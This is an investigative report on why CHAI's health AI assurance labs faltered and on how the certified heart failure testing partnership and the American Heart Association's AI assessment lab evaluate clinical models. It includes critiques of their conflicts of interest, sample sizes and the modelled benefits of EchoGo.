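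Participants also saw value in testing a product for a hospital that was considering buying it, but they disagreed about who should pay. A doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should, since buyers already pay to try products out. Others wanted the developer to contribute because it would profit from the sale. Some warned that a developer that paid might expect approval in return and would probably add the cost to its price anyway. The doctor then suggested splitting the cost, with the developer's share rising over time.

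The variety of products made the labs even harder to finance. One participant compared it to the difference between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A lab might not find enough customers to survive if it specialized in one kind of imaging software, but it would struggle to test any product in depth if it accepted every kind.

Rural hospitals had perhaps the most to gain, because they can rarely check a developer's claims themselves. They could have used the public registry if CHAI did not charge for access. But if the registry were free, each hospital could wait for another to pay for the test and then read the result. One participant guessed that health systems together spend hundreds of millions of dollars evaluating products, each only as well as it can afford, but nobody at the meeting had a way to pool that money.

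### Why CHAI gave up the labs

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. CHAI announced no change until June. On 3 June Anderson assured members that the labs were "not dead", then described the change as a matter of "naming conventions". By early 2026 he was calling the idea a misstep.

He attributed this to CHAI misjudging what hospitals wanted. It had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring products already in use. He recalled a conversation in early 2025 with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to do the same for many more.

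This account warrants caution. Anderson gave it after months of denying that much had changed. He also said that many of the companies once interested in running labs had become CHAI's new partners, but three of those partners told Fierce Healthcare that they had joined CHAI or begun a formal relationship with it only in 2025. One of the three had probably been in contact earlier.

The October 2024 meeting is better evidence of weak demand because it took place before the election, when the participants had no retreat from the plan to justify. Thirty-two organisations wanted to run labs, but no comparable group of customers had offered to pay them.

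The other explanation is political. The best-known attack on CHAI cannot support this explanation, because it came about eight months after the collapse. On 2 October 2025, the Washington Examiner published *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* under the names of Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner. They accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate start-ups, and said that HHS would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. O'Neill told Politico that CHAI could become a "cartel", and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called it one when he reposted the article.

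The attack hurt CHAI. Microsoft and Amazon left, although Anderson said that no hospital or other care provider did. He had not expected the attack. Trump's transition team had met CHAI within days of the November 2024 election, and he said that several HHS agencies met with it in the following months at the administration's request. As late as July 2025, he attended the launch of the administration's AI plan at the White House.

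CHAI could still have lost political support before anyone attacked it in public. Califf, Tripathi and Tazbaz, the officials who had championed the labs, left office in January 2025, shortly after four Republican lawmakers asked HHS to drop the labs. Their departure left little prospect of the rules mentioned in the department's strategy. Those rules could have brought the labs the customers they lacked, because developers pay for tests that they need in order to sell their products.

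Weak demand is therefore the better-supported explanation, but demand was weak partly because nobody required the tests. The change of government probably removed the best chance of a requirement, though this is an inference, since Anderson's account covers only what hospitals wanted.

Interest in evaluation also continued. In December 2025 HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in medical care, and evaluation and benchmarking were among the main needs respondents raised. At the event recorded in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), HHS official Arman Sharma said that people look to the government for a signal of which products are good and which are bad. People could want that signal from the government and still be unwilling to buy it from a private lab.

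### Monitoring software and certified hospitals

In May 2025, CHAI certified a partnership to test heart failure models, and by October it had certified two labs, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. The American Heart Association has been developing a smaller lab for cardiovascular products. Most of CHAI's new partners, however, do a different kind of work.

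In June 2025 it named four companies, Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum, whose products help hospitals manage the AI they already have. This work, usually called AI governance, includes checking whether a model still performs well and whether it works better for some patients than for others. Mara Lederman, Signal1's chief operating officer, told Fierce Healthcare that as hospitals went from 50 tools to 100 and then 300, they were outgrowing the procedures they had set up for trials.

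Software of this kind could provide the continuing checks that the JAMA paper called for. It would have suited Michigan, whose sepsis alarm needed monitoring when its patients changed. But the hospital is monitoring itself, and only after it has bought the product. Signal1 can give customers its findings in CHAI's model card format, but this does little for the next hospital considering the same product unless someone shares the card.

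CHAI's endorsement of these companies has also changed. In February 2026 a Signal1 representative said that CHAI was rebranding the programme and had asked the companies to immediately stop calling themselves certified. CHAI now calls it a "Partner Program".

Other organisations certify hospitals rather than products. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and had already written AI guidance with CHAI, began certifying responsible use of AI in June 2026. Applicants must show that they manage data well, reduce risk and bias, monitor and evaluate safety, and train their staff (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The Joint Commission designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as large health systems. The first to earn it was a large system, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, whose medical informatics chief said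 it had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*).

The Consumer Technology Association and URAC, another health care accreditor, announced certification programmes in the second half of 2025. Fierce Healthcare describes a wave of such certifications, which care providers and developers can use to align their practices with technical and ethical standards.

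A certificate for good practice does not show how accurate a particular model is. A hospital could meet all of the Joint Commission's requirements and still buy an alarm as poor as Epic's original one. The hospital should discover the problem sooner than one that monitors nothing, but patients would be exposed to the alarm in the meantime.

HHS is meanwhile funding tests of AI without funding labs. Its research agency, ARPA-H, is paying some teams to build an AI agent that could diagnose heart failure patients and change their medication, and others to build a system for supervising such agents. Health systems will then test the technology in randomised trials. These trials would provide the kind of evidence that Nemati wanted, but only for products the government has commissioned, not for the many that hospitals can already buy.

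### State sandboxes

By late 2026 Anderson had turned his attention to the states, several of which were setting up regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company gets temporary relief from certain rules so it can test a product under government supervision. ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2* lists Delaware, Utah and Texas among the states that have adopted AI sandboxes.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and authorised it to run an AI lab. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) praises the arrangement for letting the state base its rules on how products perform in practice. Doctronic, one of the participating companies, uses AI to help renew existing prescriptions, which could help patients in places with few doctors. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise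 every request.

Despite that safeguard, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the board argued a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Anderson considers renewals fairly low-risk but agreed that a patient's latest blood test might be a reason to change or stop a drug. The pilot was still in its first phase in November.

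A sandbox can supply evidence that stored records lack, because real patients and clinicians use the product. The state also has a clear role, since it decides who takes part and on what terms. But patients bear some of the risk of the test, and the sandbox covers a limited range of products. Companies apply because a rule restricts what they want to do, so the developer of a billing program or sepsis alarm that is already legal to sell has little reason to apply.

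Anderson had earlier supported the SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's proposal for a federal version, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes*. He still hopes for a national framework. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Anderson told a conference that autumn that companies may decide the smaller states are "not worth it" if they have to satisfy 50 different sets of rules.

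In an interview published on 2 December 2026, Anderson said that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). States that want such proof will also have to decide how much is enough. Anderson has asked whether a sepsis algorithm would be good enough with 95% accuracy, or with 80% or 70%, and said that nobody knows. Accuracy alone would be a poor standard for a sepsis alarm, because most patients do not have sepsis and an alarm that never sounded would still be correct for all of them.

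## How the first certified lab was set up to test heart failure models

The partnership CHAI certified in May 2025 was the closest CHAI came to the kind of lab it had first proposed. BeeKeeperAI, a company in Austin, Texas, supplied the software, EscrowAI. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied patient records. Developers of models for chronic heart failure, a lasting condition in which the heart pumps too weakly, could pay to test them on those records. In its announcement, BeeKeeperAI said the data would cover patients' medical care, demographics and social circumstances.

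BeeKeeperAI began at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Its founders had built algorithms there that worked well on local patients but less well on more varied data, according to the website of Blum, the company's chief executive. They struggled to get records from other hospitals to improve the algorithms. Developers are also wary of sharing their models. In October 2024, CHAI's members worried about sending products to a competing institution. Mount Sinai could be such a competitor, since it also runs its own AI Assurance Lab, separate from the certified partnership, to check the AI used in its hospitals. EscrowAI was designed so that hospitals would not have to hand over their records and developers would not have to hand over their models.

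### How the model and the records meet

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt the file to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the file in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates so that even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read what is in it.

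Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023) and BeeKeeperAI's *EscrowAI v1.5.1 System Capabilities* (2024) describe the main stages of a test:

1. The developer and the data holder agree on a written statement of the model, the records it needs, the results to report and any conflicts of interest.
2. The data holder selects the records, encrypts them on its own computers and stores them in its own cloud account.
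3. The developer encrypts the model on its own computers and uploads it to EscrowAI, which packages it to run in the protected environment.
4. EscrowAI starts that environment inside the data holder's cloud account, and the hardware confirms that the environment is genuine.
5. The model and the records enter the environment, which decrypts them and runs the model.
6. The model produces a report on its performance and on the general characteristics of the patients. EscrowAI checks the contents of the report, and only the report leaves.
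7. EscrowAI destroys the environment. A tamper-proof ledger keeps a record of which version of the model ran on which data set.

BeeKeeperAI adds that the health system approves the report before the developer receives it.

The fourth step, attestation, allows two organisations to use the same environment without trusting each other. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attestable Audits* how it works in a similar system they built. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract. The model's owner compares the fingerprint with that of software it already trusts and checks the signature against the chip maker's public key. It sends the model only if both checks pass, and encrypts it so that only this environment can open it. If somebody had altered the software to secretly copy models, the fingerprint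 would be different and the owner could refuse to send the model.

### What the encryption leaves exposed

The main benefit is that the hospital keeps its records and the developer keeps its model, with BeeKeeperAI never taking possession of either. The hospital also does not have to remove identifying details, which can be medically important. For example, deleting the dates from a heart failure patient's record would hide how quickly the patient was gaining weight.

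The protection depends on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues point out that everyone has to trust its manufacturer, and they cite several known attacks on these environments. An attacker who broke into one could get both the records and the model.

Test results can also reveal patients' information. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026), a review of 87 studies of privacy technology, describes attacks that use a model's output to work out whose records it contains. More simply, if a test report gives results for a group of only two or three patients, a reader who knows one of them might learn what happened to that person. EscrowAI's check on the report is meant to prevent such leaks, but Ay and colleagues found that newer approaches, including trusted execution environments, still lacked complete protection from start to finish. They also warn against treating privacy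 technology as a substitute for compliance.

Encryption doesn't make the records accurate, and it can make errors harder to find. Suppose one hospital recorded weight in pounds and the model expected kilograms. A tester who could see the records would probably notice the implausibly high weights, but a developer using EscrowAI would see only a poor score.

Alan Czeszynski, BeeKeeperAI's vice president of product, told Microsoft that the system could prove "with absolute certainty" that a developer had not seen the test data before running its final algorithm. This claim is too strong because the ledger records only what happened inside EscrowAI, and the developer might have obtained some of the same patients' records under an earlier agreement. A developer could also run one version, study the report, adjust the model and run it again on the same patients. After several rounds, the score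 would partly reflect those particular patients, and the model would probably do worse on new ones. The ledger would record every run, but a hospital would need to see it to benefit from that record.

Confidential computing can be expensive for large models. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small language model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, cost $5.80 in their protected environment, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the protected memory. The compressed version scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version on the graphics chip scored 59%. A hospital buying the full version would learn little from a test of the compressed one. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with a protected mode to bring the extra cost down to about five times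 that of normal use. These problems are not serious for a simple risk score, but they could be for programs that draft doctors' notes.

### What the handbook requires

CHAI certified the partnership under the handbook by Hill, which divides the work between four parties:

| Party | In this partnership | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | CHAI | Writes the rules, certifies and audits testers, and reviews model cards before publication |
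| Customer | The developer | States the product's intended use, writes the test plan and data specification, and defines the results to report |
| Data holder | Mount Sinai and Morehouse | Prepares and prices the records, attests that they meet the specification, and keeps an unalterable copy for the project |
| Tester | BeeKeeperAI | Provides the secure environment, keeps auditable records and a copy of the tested product, and signs a letter of attestation |

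The data attestations are 18 yes-or-no questions, with room for evidence. They cover, for instance, whether the data represent diverse populations, whether the holder updates them regularly, and whether it collected them the same way at every site. A holder that answers "yes" to the question about diversity should include a demographic breakdown, but Hill sets no minimum number of patients, hospitals or members of any group.

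The handbook requires testers to have a SOC 2 Type II security report, with an exception for those still working towards one. BeeKeeperAI seems to have benefited from this exception. CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI*, a public disclosure page about the software, lists the company as having a Type I report, which covers the design of its security controls on a single date, and expecting full Type II status by August 2025.

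Under the conflict-of-interest policy, everyone involved must declare relevant financial interests and partnerships in writing before signing a service agreement. A data holder must not have exclusive control over the validation. If it also sells AI models, it must keep that business separate from its work on the test. Hill also forbids the parties from withholding unfavourable data or reporting results selectively.

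Penalties for wilful or negligent violations of this policy range from a warning to removal from CHAI's list. The same scale applies if a tester lets its SOC 2 report lapse. Hill promises regular audits, but CHAI receives a test's results only if the customer agrees in writing. Without the results, an auditor would find it hard to tell whether a report left out bad ones. CHAI also has few people to do the audits, since its *Building Trust, Together* (2026) puts its core staff at fewer than ten.

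At the end of a test, the tester signs a letter of attestation covering the algorithm's version, its outputs and the data holder's attestation. The letter gives a hospital good reason to believe that a particular model produced particular results on particular records, but it does not show that those were the right records or results to examine.

### Whether the test was independent

CHAI had planned something stricter. In October 2024, CHAI (2024) announced a draft certification scheme developed with the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body that accredits laboratories. The scheme followed ISO 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. In its plans for lab certification, CHAI wrote that the standard helps ensure that labs are "free of any commercial conflicts of interests". The 2025 handbook does not mention ISO 17025, and it calls for testers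 to disclose and minimise conflicts rather than avoid them altogether.

The change mattered for this partnership because one of the data holders partly owned the tester. Mount Sinai's medical school took part in a $12.1 million funding round that BeeKeeperAI announced in 2023. UCSF also invested. BeeKeeperAI disclosed Mount Sinai's investment in its 2025 announcement, and CHAI disclosed it on its page about the software, where it also describes the validation process as "free from conflicts of interest".

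Mount Sinai profits from its investment when BeeKeeperAI gets more business, and developers pay for tests even when their models fail, so the investment gives it no direct reason to want any particular model to pass. But developers choose which lab tests their products, and they may prefer one whose reports help them sell. Experimental evidence from other industries suggests that inspectors paid by the companies they inspect report fewer problems. Disclosure lets a hospital take this incentive into account but does not remove it.

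The developer's control over the test is a bigger weakness. If Epic had brought its original sepsis alarm to a lab under these rules, it could have specified the same definition and timing that had produced its own high AUROC. Even if everyone had followed the procedure honestly, the letter of attestation would have supported a flattering score. The developer of a heart failure model could similarly count only readmissions to the same hospital, so a patient readmitted elsewhere would be counted as not readmitted.

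Hill also tells the customer to build the assurance outputs into "a reporting function contained in the algorithm", so the developer may write the code that scores its own model. Since the model stays encrypted, the tester cannot read that code, and a mistake in it could go unnoticed. BeeKeeperAI lists standardised reporting among EscrowAI's features. This would reduce the risk if EscrowAI calculated the scores itself, but Microsoft describes the algorithm as producing the report.

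CHAI's test frameworks were supposed to limit the developer's choice of measures by setting those that a validation report must include. Hill gives the example of a framework for sepsis prediction. There may not have been one for heart failure, which is not among the working groups on specific uses listed in slides by Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy. Without a framework, the developer would have chosen the measures.

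The audit trail is more useful because it makes it hard to test one version of a model and advertise the result for another, or to replace inconvenient records afterwards. In a dispute, an investigator could establish exactly what had been run. But hospitals have no automatic right to see the trail, and the developer decides whether to publish even the scores.

Schnabl and colleagues use much the same technology for a more independent test. In their design, an auditor agrees on the test code and data with a regulator, and the protected environment keeps both secret from the developer. The environment then publishes the signed result in a public log, so a user can later check that the model answering a question is the one that was tested. This design would have resolved most objections to CHAI's arrangement, but it requires someone other than the developer to commission the audit.

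### How many patients a subgroup claim needs

BeeKeeperAI presented the partnership as a way to find out whether models work for patients with few resources. Morehouse was particularly interested in how social and economic conditions affect heart failure. A test can answer such questions only if it includes enough patients from each group, and under the handbook the customer decides how many that is.

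Suppose that a model catches 90 of the 100 patients in a test who later have to return to hospital. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. A simple formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of true cases. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points either way. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

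If only 20 of the cases come from a particular ethnic group and the model catches 18 of them, the sensitivity is still 90%, but the margin of error grows to 13 points.

The formula is only approximate for samples this small. For the group of 20, it gives an upper limit of 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a range of 70% to 97%, so the model might be missing anywhere from 3% to 30% of the cases in that group.

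Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If the model caught 90 of 100 cases in one group and 16 of 20 in another, the gap would be 10 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The model might be much worse for the smaller group, or there might be no difference. A report that found "no significant difference" would be accurate but could still mislead a hospital into thinking the model was fair.

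The test needs many more patients than cases. If 20% of patients return to hospital and the smaller group makes up 20% of the records, the data holders would need 2,500 patients, including 500 from that group, to get 100 cases from it. Cutting the margin of error from 6 points to 3 would take about 385 cases from the group, and therefore more than 9,600 patients. If the model also needs heart scans or genetic data, only patients who have had those tests count towards the total.

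Morehouse's records could help a great deal if they include many patients from groups that are scarce at Mount Sinai. BeeKeeperAI's announcement gave no patient numbers, although both schools promised to publish catalogues of their data. Fierce Healthcare described the data set as nationally representative, which is doubtful because the records come from two medical schools in New York and Atlanta.

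### Open for business, with no models to test

When the partnership opened, it was not testing any models and had none lined up. Michael Blum told Fierce Healthcare that many start-ups that believed they were ready for validation were at an earlier stage. Others, he said, were already selling their product, and another validation "could create waves for them". A bad result would hurt a developer with paying customers much more than a good one would help, even though products already on sale are the ones hospitals most need somebody to check.

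Blum would not give a price, saying it would depend on the data, how long the developer needed them and how complicated the model was. A simple model that took a week or two would be "not particularly expensive", while one that combined records, scans and genetic data would cost more. According to CHAI's page, the software's price depends on the number of places where the data are held and the length of the project in months. Data holders also quote a price for their records, so adding hospitals is likely to raise the bill. This pricing discourages testing at several hospitals, which would be the most informative kind of test because the sepsis studies showed how much a model's performance can vary from one hospital to another.

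The partnership did not offer local validation, which means testing a model on a hospital's own patients. A hospital in Ohio would have to arrange any such test itself, though it could read how the model had performed in New York and Atlanta if the developer chose to share the report. EscrowAI is designed to run wherever a data holder keeps its records, so the software was not the obstacle. CHAI wanted to add testers around the country with about 30 health systems, but in May 2025 it had no candidates in the Mountain West, the Pacific Northwest or the Southwest.

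Blum hoped to support dozens of other uses within three to six months, including hospital billing software. He said that Mount Sinai and Morehouse had already prepared their main data set, so a test could take as little as a week. According to CHAI's page, apparently written at about the same time, the two schools were still using EscrowAI to establish that data set.

BeeKeeperAI's list of its posts and press releases, which runs to October 2025, includes no completed validation of a heart failure model. Fierce Healthcare's February 2026 investigation of CHAI doesn't mention one either. CHAI (2026) counted working-group members, downloads and event attendees among its achievements for the previous year, but no tested models. A developer may have completed a test and kept the result private, as the rules allow. CHAI does describe EscrowAI on its page as in active use for validating models,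 but it doesn't name any of them.

The technology had worked before. In 2022, BeeKeeperAI announced that scientists from the drug company Novartis and UCSF had used it to train and validate an algorithm for a rare childhood condition. The developer in that project wanted access to the data, but the heart failure lab had to find developers who wanted their models evaluated independently.

CHAI had by then moved towards helping hospitals oversee AI they already use. In February 2026, it asked participants to stop calling themselves certified. Signal1 had signed its certification agreement only four months earlier. The request presumably also applied to BeeKeeperAI, which belonged to the same programme, though Fierce Healthcare did not single it out or report any wrongdoing by the company. CHAI's page, with a 2026 copyright notice, still called EscrowAI "CHAI-Certified".

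The Partner Program that replaced certification requires less of CHAI. When the software company Credo AI joined in 2026, it said that partners attest to their own compliance with CHAI's recommended controls and then review those controls with CHAI. Organisations that plan to use a partner's product are advised to verify the controls themselves before deploying it. A small hospital without the staff to test AI may find it no easier to check the company that tests it.

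## A heart charity's lab paid by the developers it assesses

The heart failure lab that CHAI certified in May 2025 opened with no models to test. Five months later the American Heart Association, a century-old charity that writes treatment guidelines, launched a lab to test AI models for heart care, which has since produced a public result. The association calls it the AI Assessment Lab or AI TORCH. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* describes it as smaller and more defined than the network CHAI had planned.

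The lab assesses models that predict heart conditions and models for related illnesses such as diabetes and kidney disease. Developers pay for the assessment, which can take place before or after FDA clearance. Dandelion Health, a New York data company, runs the model on patients' records, and an expert panel then reviews the results and can add clinical recommendations. The lab produces a technical report on the model's performance and an impact report that estimates the model's economic effect on a hospital that buys it. The association and Dandelion planned to start monitoring models in hospitals during 2026.

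Dandelion has records of more than 10 million patients, with identifying details removed. The records come from health systems including Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, Texas Health Resources and Sanford Health, according to Fox's *Dandelion Health launches pilot to evaluate AI performance and potential bias*. The collection includes more than three million electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and hundreds of thousands of echocardiograms, or ultrasound scans of the heart (Clinical Research News' *Five Health Systems Picking Dandelion Health To Advance Clinical AI* (2024)).

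### A stand-in for a hospital's own patients

A developer trying to sell to a particular hospital can ask Dandelion to test its model on a proxy data set of patients who resemble that hospital's. Elliott Green, Dandelion's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that this gives a hospital an "extra level of surety" about how the model would perform for its own patients.

Suppose that a model catches 90% of cases among patients under 65 and 75% among older patients. If 60% of the cases in Dandelion's records are in the younger group, the model's overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%. A rural hospital where only 20% of cases are in the younger group should expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 75% = 78%. Dandelion could estimate this by selecting patients until the age mix matched the hospital's. In general,

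expected sensitivity = Σ (hospital's share of cases in group g) × (sensitivity in group g in the records).

The calculation works only if the model is as accurate for a 70-year-old at the rural hospital as for one in Dandelion's records. Dandelion Health's *Validating AI for Impact* describes a case where such an assumption failed. An ECG model did well overall but poorly at one small community hospital. The company first looked for an explanation in the patients, but the cause was the hospital's older ECG machines, which took 250 readings a second. The developer had trained the model on machines that took 500 or 1,000. A proxy data set matched on age, sex and ethnicity, but drawn from hospitals with newer machines, would have hidden the problem.

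Local validation would have exposed it, because the hospital would have used recordings from its own machines. But a hospital that cannot run its own test learns more from a proxy result than from a national average.

### Looking for heart failure in one video clip

The lab's public result concerns EchoGo Heart Failure, made by Ultromics, a company that began at the University of Oxford. EchoGo analyses a single video clip from a routine echocardiogram and classifies the patient as likely or not to have heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF). In this condition the heart is usually too stiff to fill properly, but doctors can easily miss it because the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. The FDA cleared EchoGo in 2022.

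In July 2026, Ultromics announced that EchoGo could have identified patients 263 days earlier than standard care, and that earlier treatment could save 477 lives per 10,000 patients over five years, or one for every 21 patients. The figures come from the American Heart Association AI Assessment Lab's *Ultromics EchoGo Heart Failure Impact Analysis Report* (2026), dated 12 March and labelled "pilot". Its pages are marked confidential, but Ultromics offers it on its website, so outsiders can check much of the method.

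| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis 263 days earlier | Delays in patients' records, assuming that doctors would have acted on EchoGo's result at once |
| Sensitivity 84.4%, specificity 81% | EchoGo's results on past scans, compared with an approximate definition of HFpEF |
| 4,173 more timely diagnoses a year | Calculation for a hypothetical health system |
| 477 deaths avoided per 10,000 patients | Economic model |
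| 406 hospital admissions avoided per 10,000 patients | Economic model |
| $1.9 million in extra revenue over five years | Economic model |

### What the lab measured

The lab ran EchoGo on old scans and compared two groups of patients with HFpEF. Doctors had diagnosed the first group within 90 days of the scan. They had not diagnosed the second group by then, but EchoGo flagged those patients. The 263 days is the average time EchoGo could have saved in the second group.

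These were real delays, but everyone in the second group had waited more than 90 days by definition, so the average was bound to be long. It leaves out patients with HFpEF whom EchoGo missed. It also depends on the assumption that patients diagnosed months after the scan already had the disease when they were scanned, but some may have developed it later.

In the lab's test, EchoGo was a little less accurate than its developer advertises. Ultromics' *Echogo® Heart Failure* gives a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 86.1%, while the lab found 84.4% and 81%. The lab's report cites the 2022 clearance but doesn't state which version the lab tested. Ultromics now sells version 2.0 and cites a different clearance for its accuracy figures.

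The lab's own figures depend on how it decided who had HFpEF. It used diagnosis codes, new prescriptions, blood tests and scan measurements. If EchoGo flagged a patient who did not meet those criteria, the lab used the H2FPEF score, which estimates the likelihood of HFpEF from age, weight and other clinical facts. The lab calls these methods imperfect. If it also used them to count cases when it calculated sensitivity, it would have left out cases that both the doctors and EchoGo missed, and EchoGo would have looked more sensitive than it was.

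Using the H2FPEF score to define the disease also meant the lab could not fairly test whether EchoGo is better than the score. That comparison would be useful to a hospital, since the score needs no new software. The association's own guidance, *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models, Biomarkers* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026), recommends a similar check of whether a new tool improves on established risk scores. It mainly covers predicting disease in people who don't yet have it, but states that many of its principles apply more widely.

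Instead, the lab compared EchoGo's 84.4% with a sensitivity of 34% for standard care, which it took from a study published in 2017. The two figures therefore come from different patients, and the rest of the results depend on the gap between them.

### How the model arrives at 477 lives

The 10,000 patients all have HFpEF, so they are only a fraction of the people scanned. The lab imagined a health system that performs 70,000 echocardiograms a year, about 46,000 of them on patients with no known heart failure, and assumed that 18% of that group, or 8,280 patients a year, have HFpEF. Raising the share diagnosed promptly from 34% to 84.4% gives the 4,173 additional timely diagnoses. On the same assumptions, 10,000 patients with HFpEF correspond to about 55,600 people scanned, so the model predicts one life saved for every 116 people scanned.

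The 18% is uncertain. The lab describes it in its table of inputs as the share of patients with HFpEF, but elsewhere as the share with diastolic dysfunction, which means the heart relaxes or fills abnormally. People can have diastolic dysfunction without heart failure. If the 18% includes many such people, the totals for the health system are too high, but the figure of 477 per 10,000 is unaffected.

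To estimate deaths, the lab used a Markov model, which divides patients into states such as "undiagnosed" and "diagnosed" and moves a set proportion between them in each round. The lab ran 60 rounds, each representing 30 days. The proportions differed between patients diagnosed early and those diagnosed late. EchoGo saves lives in the model by moving patients from the late group to the early one.

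The report lists death rates among the inputs but gives no values for them in its text. It is still possible to work out roughly how large the assumed benefit was. EchoGo adds 84.4 − 34 = 50.4 timely diagnoses per 100 patients, or 5,040 per 10,000. If d is the amount by which a timely diagnosis lowers a patient's risk of dying within five years, then

5,040 × d = 477, so d = 0.095.

The model therefore implies that a timely diagnosis lowers the risk of death by about 9.5 percentage points, which saves one life for every 10.6 extra timely diagnoses. If half of the patients diagnosed late died within five years, timely diagnosis would have to cut that death rate by about a quarter.

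No doctor in the study had acted on EchoGo's results, so the lab did not observe it having this effect. Instead, the lab compared patients whom doctors had diagnosed early with those diagnosed late. The two groups also differed in other ways; for example, the early group was sicker. To make them more alike, the lab kept only patients who eventually received a heart failure diagnosis and gave some more weight than others. It still thinks differences in severity probably affected the results. Keeping only diagnosed patients could also exaggerate the benefit, because it excludes people whom EchoGo flagged but who never became ill enough for a diagnosis.

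The estimate of avoided hospital admissions depends even more clearly on an assumption. In the lab's inputs, patients diagnosed early under standard care went into hospital 0.48 times a year, and those diagnosed late 0.43 times. At those rates, moving patients into the early group would increase admissions by roughly 1,260 per 10,000 patients over five years, ignoring deaths. But the lab gave patients diagnosed early by EchoGo a rate of 0.44, apparently because it assumed that EchoGo would find some of them before they became acutely ill. This change alone turns the increase into a reduction of about the size Ultromics announced. The assumption is plausible, but only a study of hospitals using EchoGo could confirm it.

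False alarms are another weakness. By the lab's figures, EchoGo would flag about 14,150 of the 46,000 patients each year, and only 49% of those flagged would have HFpEF. The lab left the later costs of false alarms out of its model for insurers and acknowledges that this may overstate the benefit. The hospital could also make money on a false alarm. It would pay Ultromics $250 for each positive report and nothing for a negative one, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay the hospital an average of $316.

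The lab ran the model 5,000 times with different inputs to allow for uncertainty. EchoGo was cost-effective in 66% of the runs, meaning that each additional year of life in good health cost less than $150,000. Ultromics left that percentage out of its announcement.

### What treatment achieves in trials

An earlier diagnosis can save lives only if it leads to something helpful, such as effective treatment. The lab expected patients to start several drugs sooner, including SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors first used for diabetes. Two large randomised trials have tested these drugs in patients whose ejection fraction was above 40%, a slightly broader group than EchoGo's.

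EMPEROR-Preserved gave 5,988 patients empagliflozin or a placebo and followed them for a median of 2.2 years. *Report from the CVOT Summit 2021* gives a hazard ratio of 0.71 for hospitalization for heart failure, meaning this happened at 71% of the rate in the placebo group. For death from cardiovascular causes, the ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.09, so the drug may have had no effect. In total, 14.1% of patients on the drug and 14.3% of those on the placebo died.

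DELIVER tested dapagliflozin in 6,263 patients over a median of 2.3 years. The drug reduced the combined risk of worsening heart failure or cardiovascular death by 18%, according to the *CVOT Summit 2022 Report*. Of the patients who took the drug, 15.9% died from any cause, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if that gap were real and kept growing at the same rate, it would reach only 2 percentage points after five years, compared with the 9.5 points the EchoGo model implies.

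Combining DELIVER with an earlier trial in patients whose hearts pump out less blood than normal gives better evidence of a survival benefit. *Dapagliflozin across the range of ejection fraction in patients with heart failure* reports that the drug reduced cardiovascular deaths by 14%, with no sign that the effect depended on ejection fraction. But that would still be too little. If S is the share of patients who would survive without treatment, a treatment that lowers the death rate by 14% throughout raises survival by S^0.86 − S, which is never more than about 5.5 percentage points.

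EchoGo's benefit could be larger than the drug trials suggest. The trials tested one drug at a time in patients who already had a diagnosis and were receiving other care, while a patient with undiagnosed HFpEF may be missing several treatments. However, patients found early may be less ill than those in the trials and have less to gain. The modelled benefit is possible, but the trials provide little support for it. Ultromics (2025) nevertheless described new therapies for HFpEF as "proven" to improve survival.

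### The association's stake in Ultromics

Ultromics used that description on 17 December 2025, when it announced an investment from the Go Red for Women Venture Fund, which belongs to the American Heart Association's venture capital arm. The announcement came two months after the lab's launch and three months before the date on the EchoGo report. Ultromics did not disclose how much it received.

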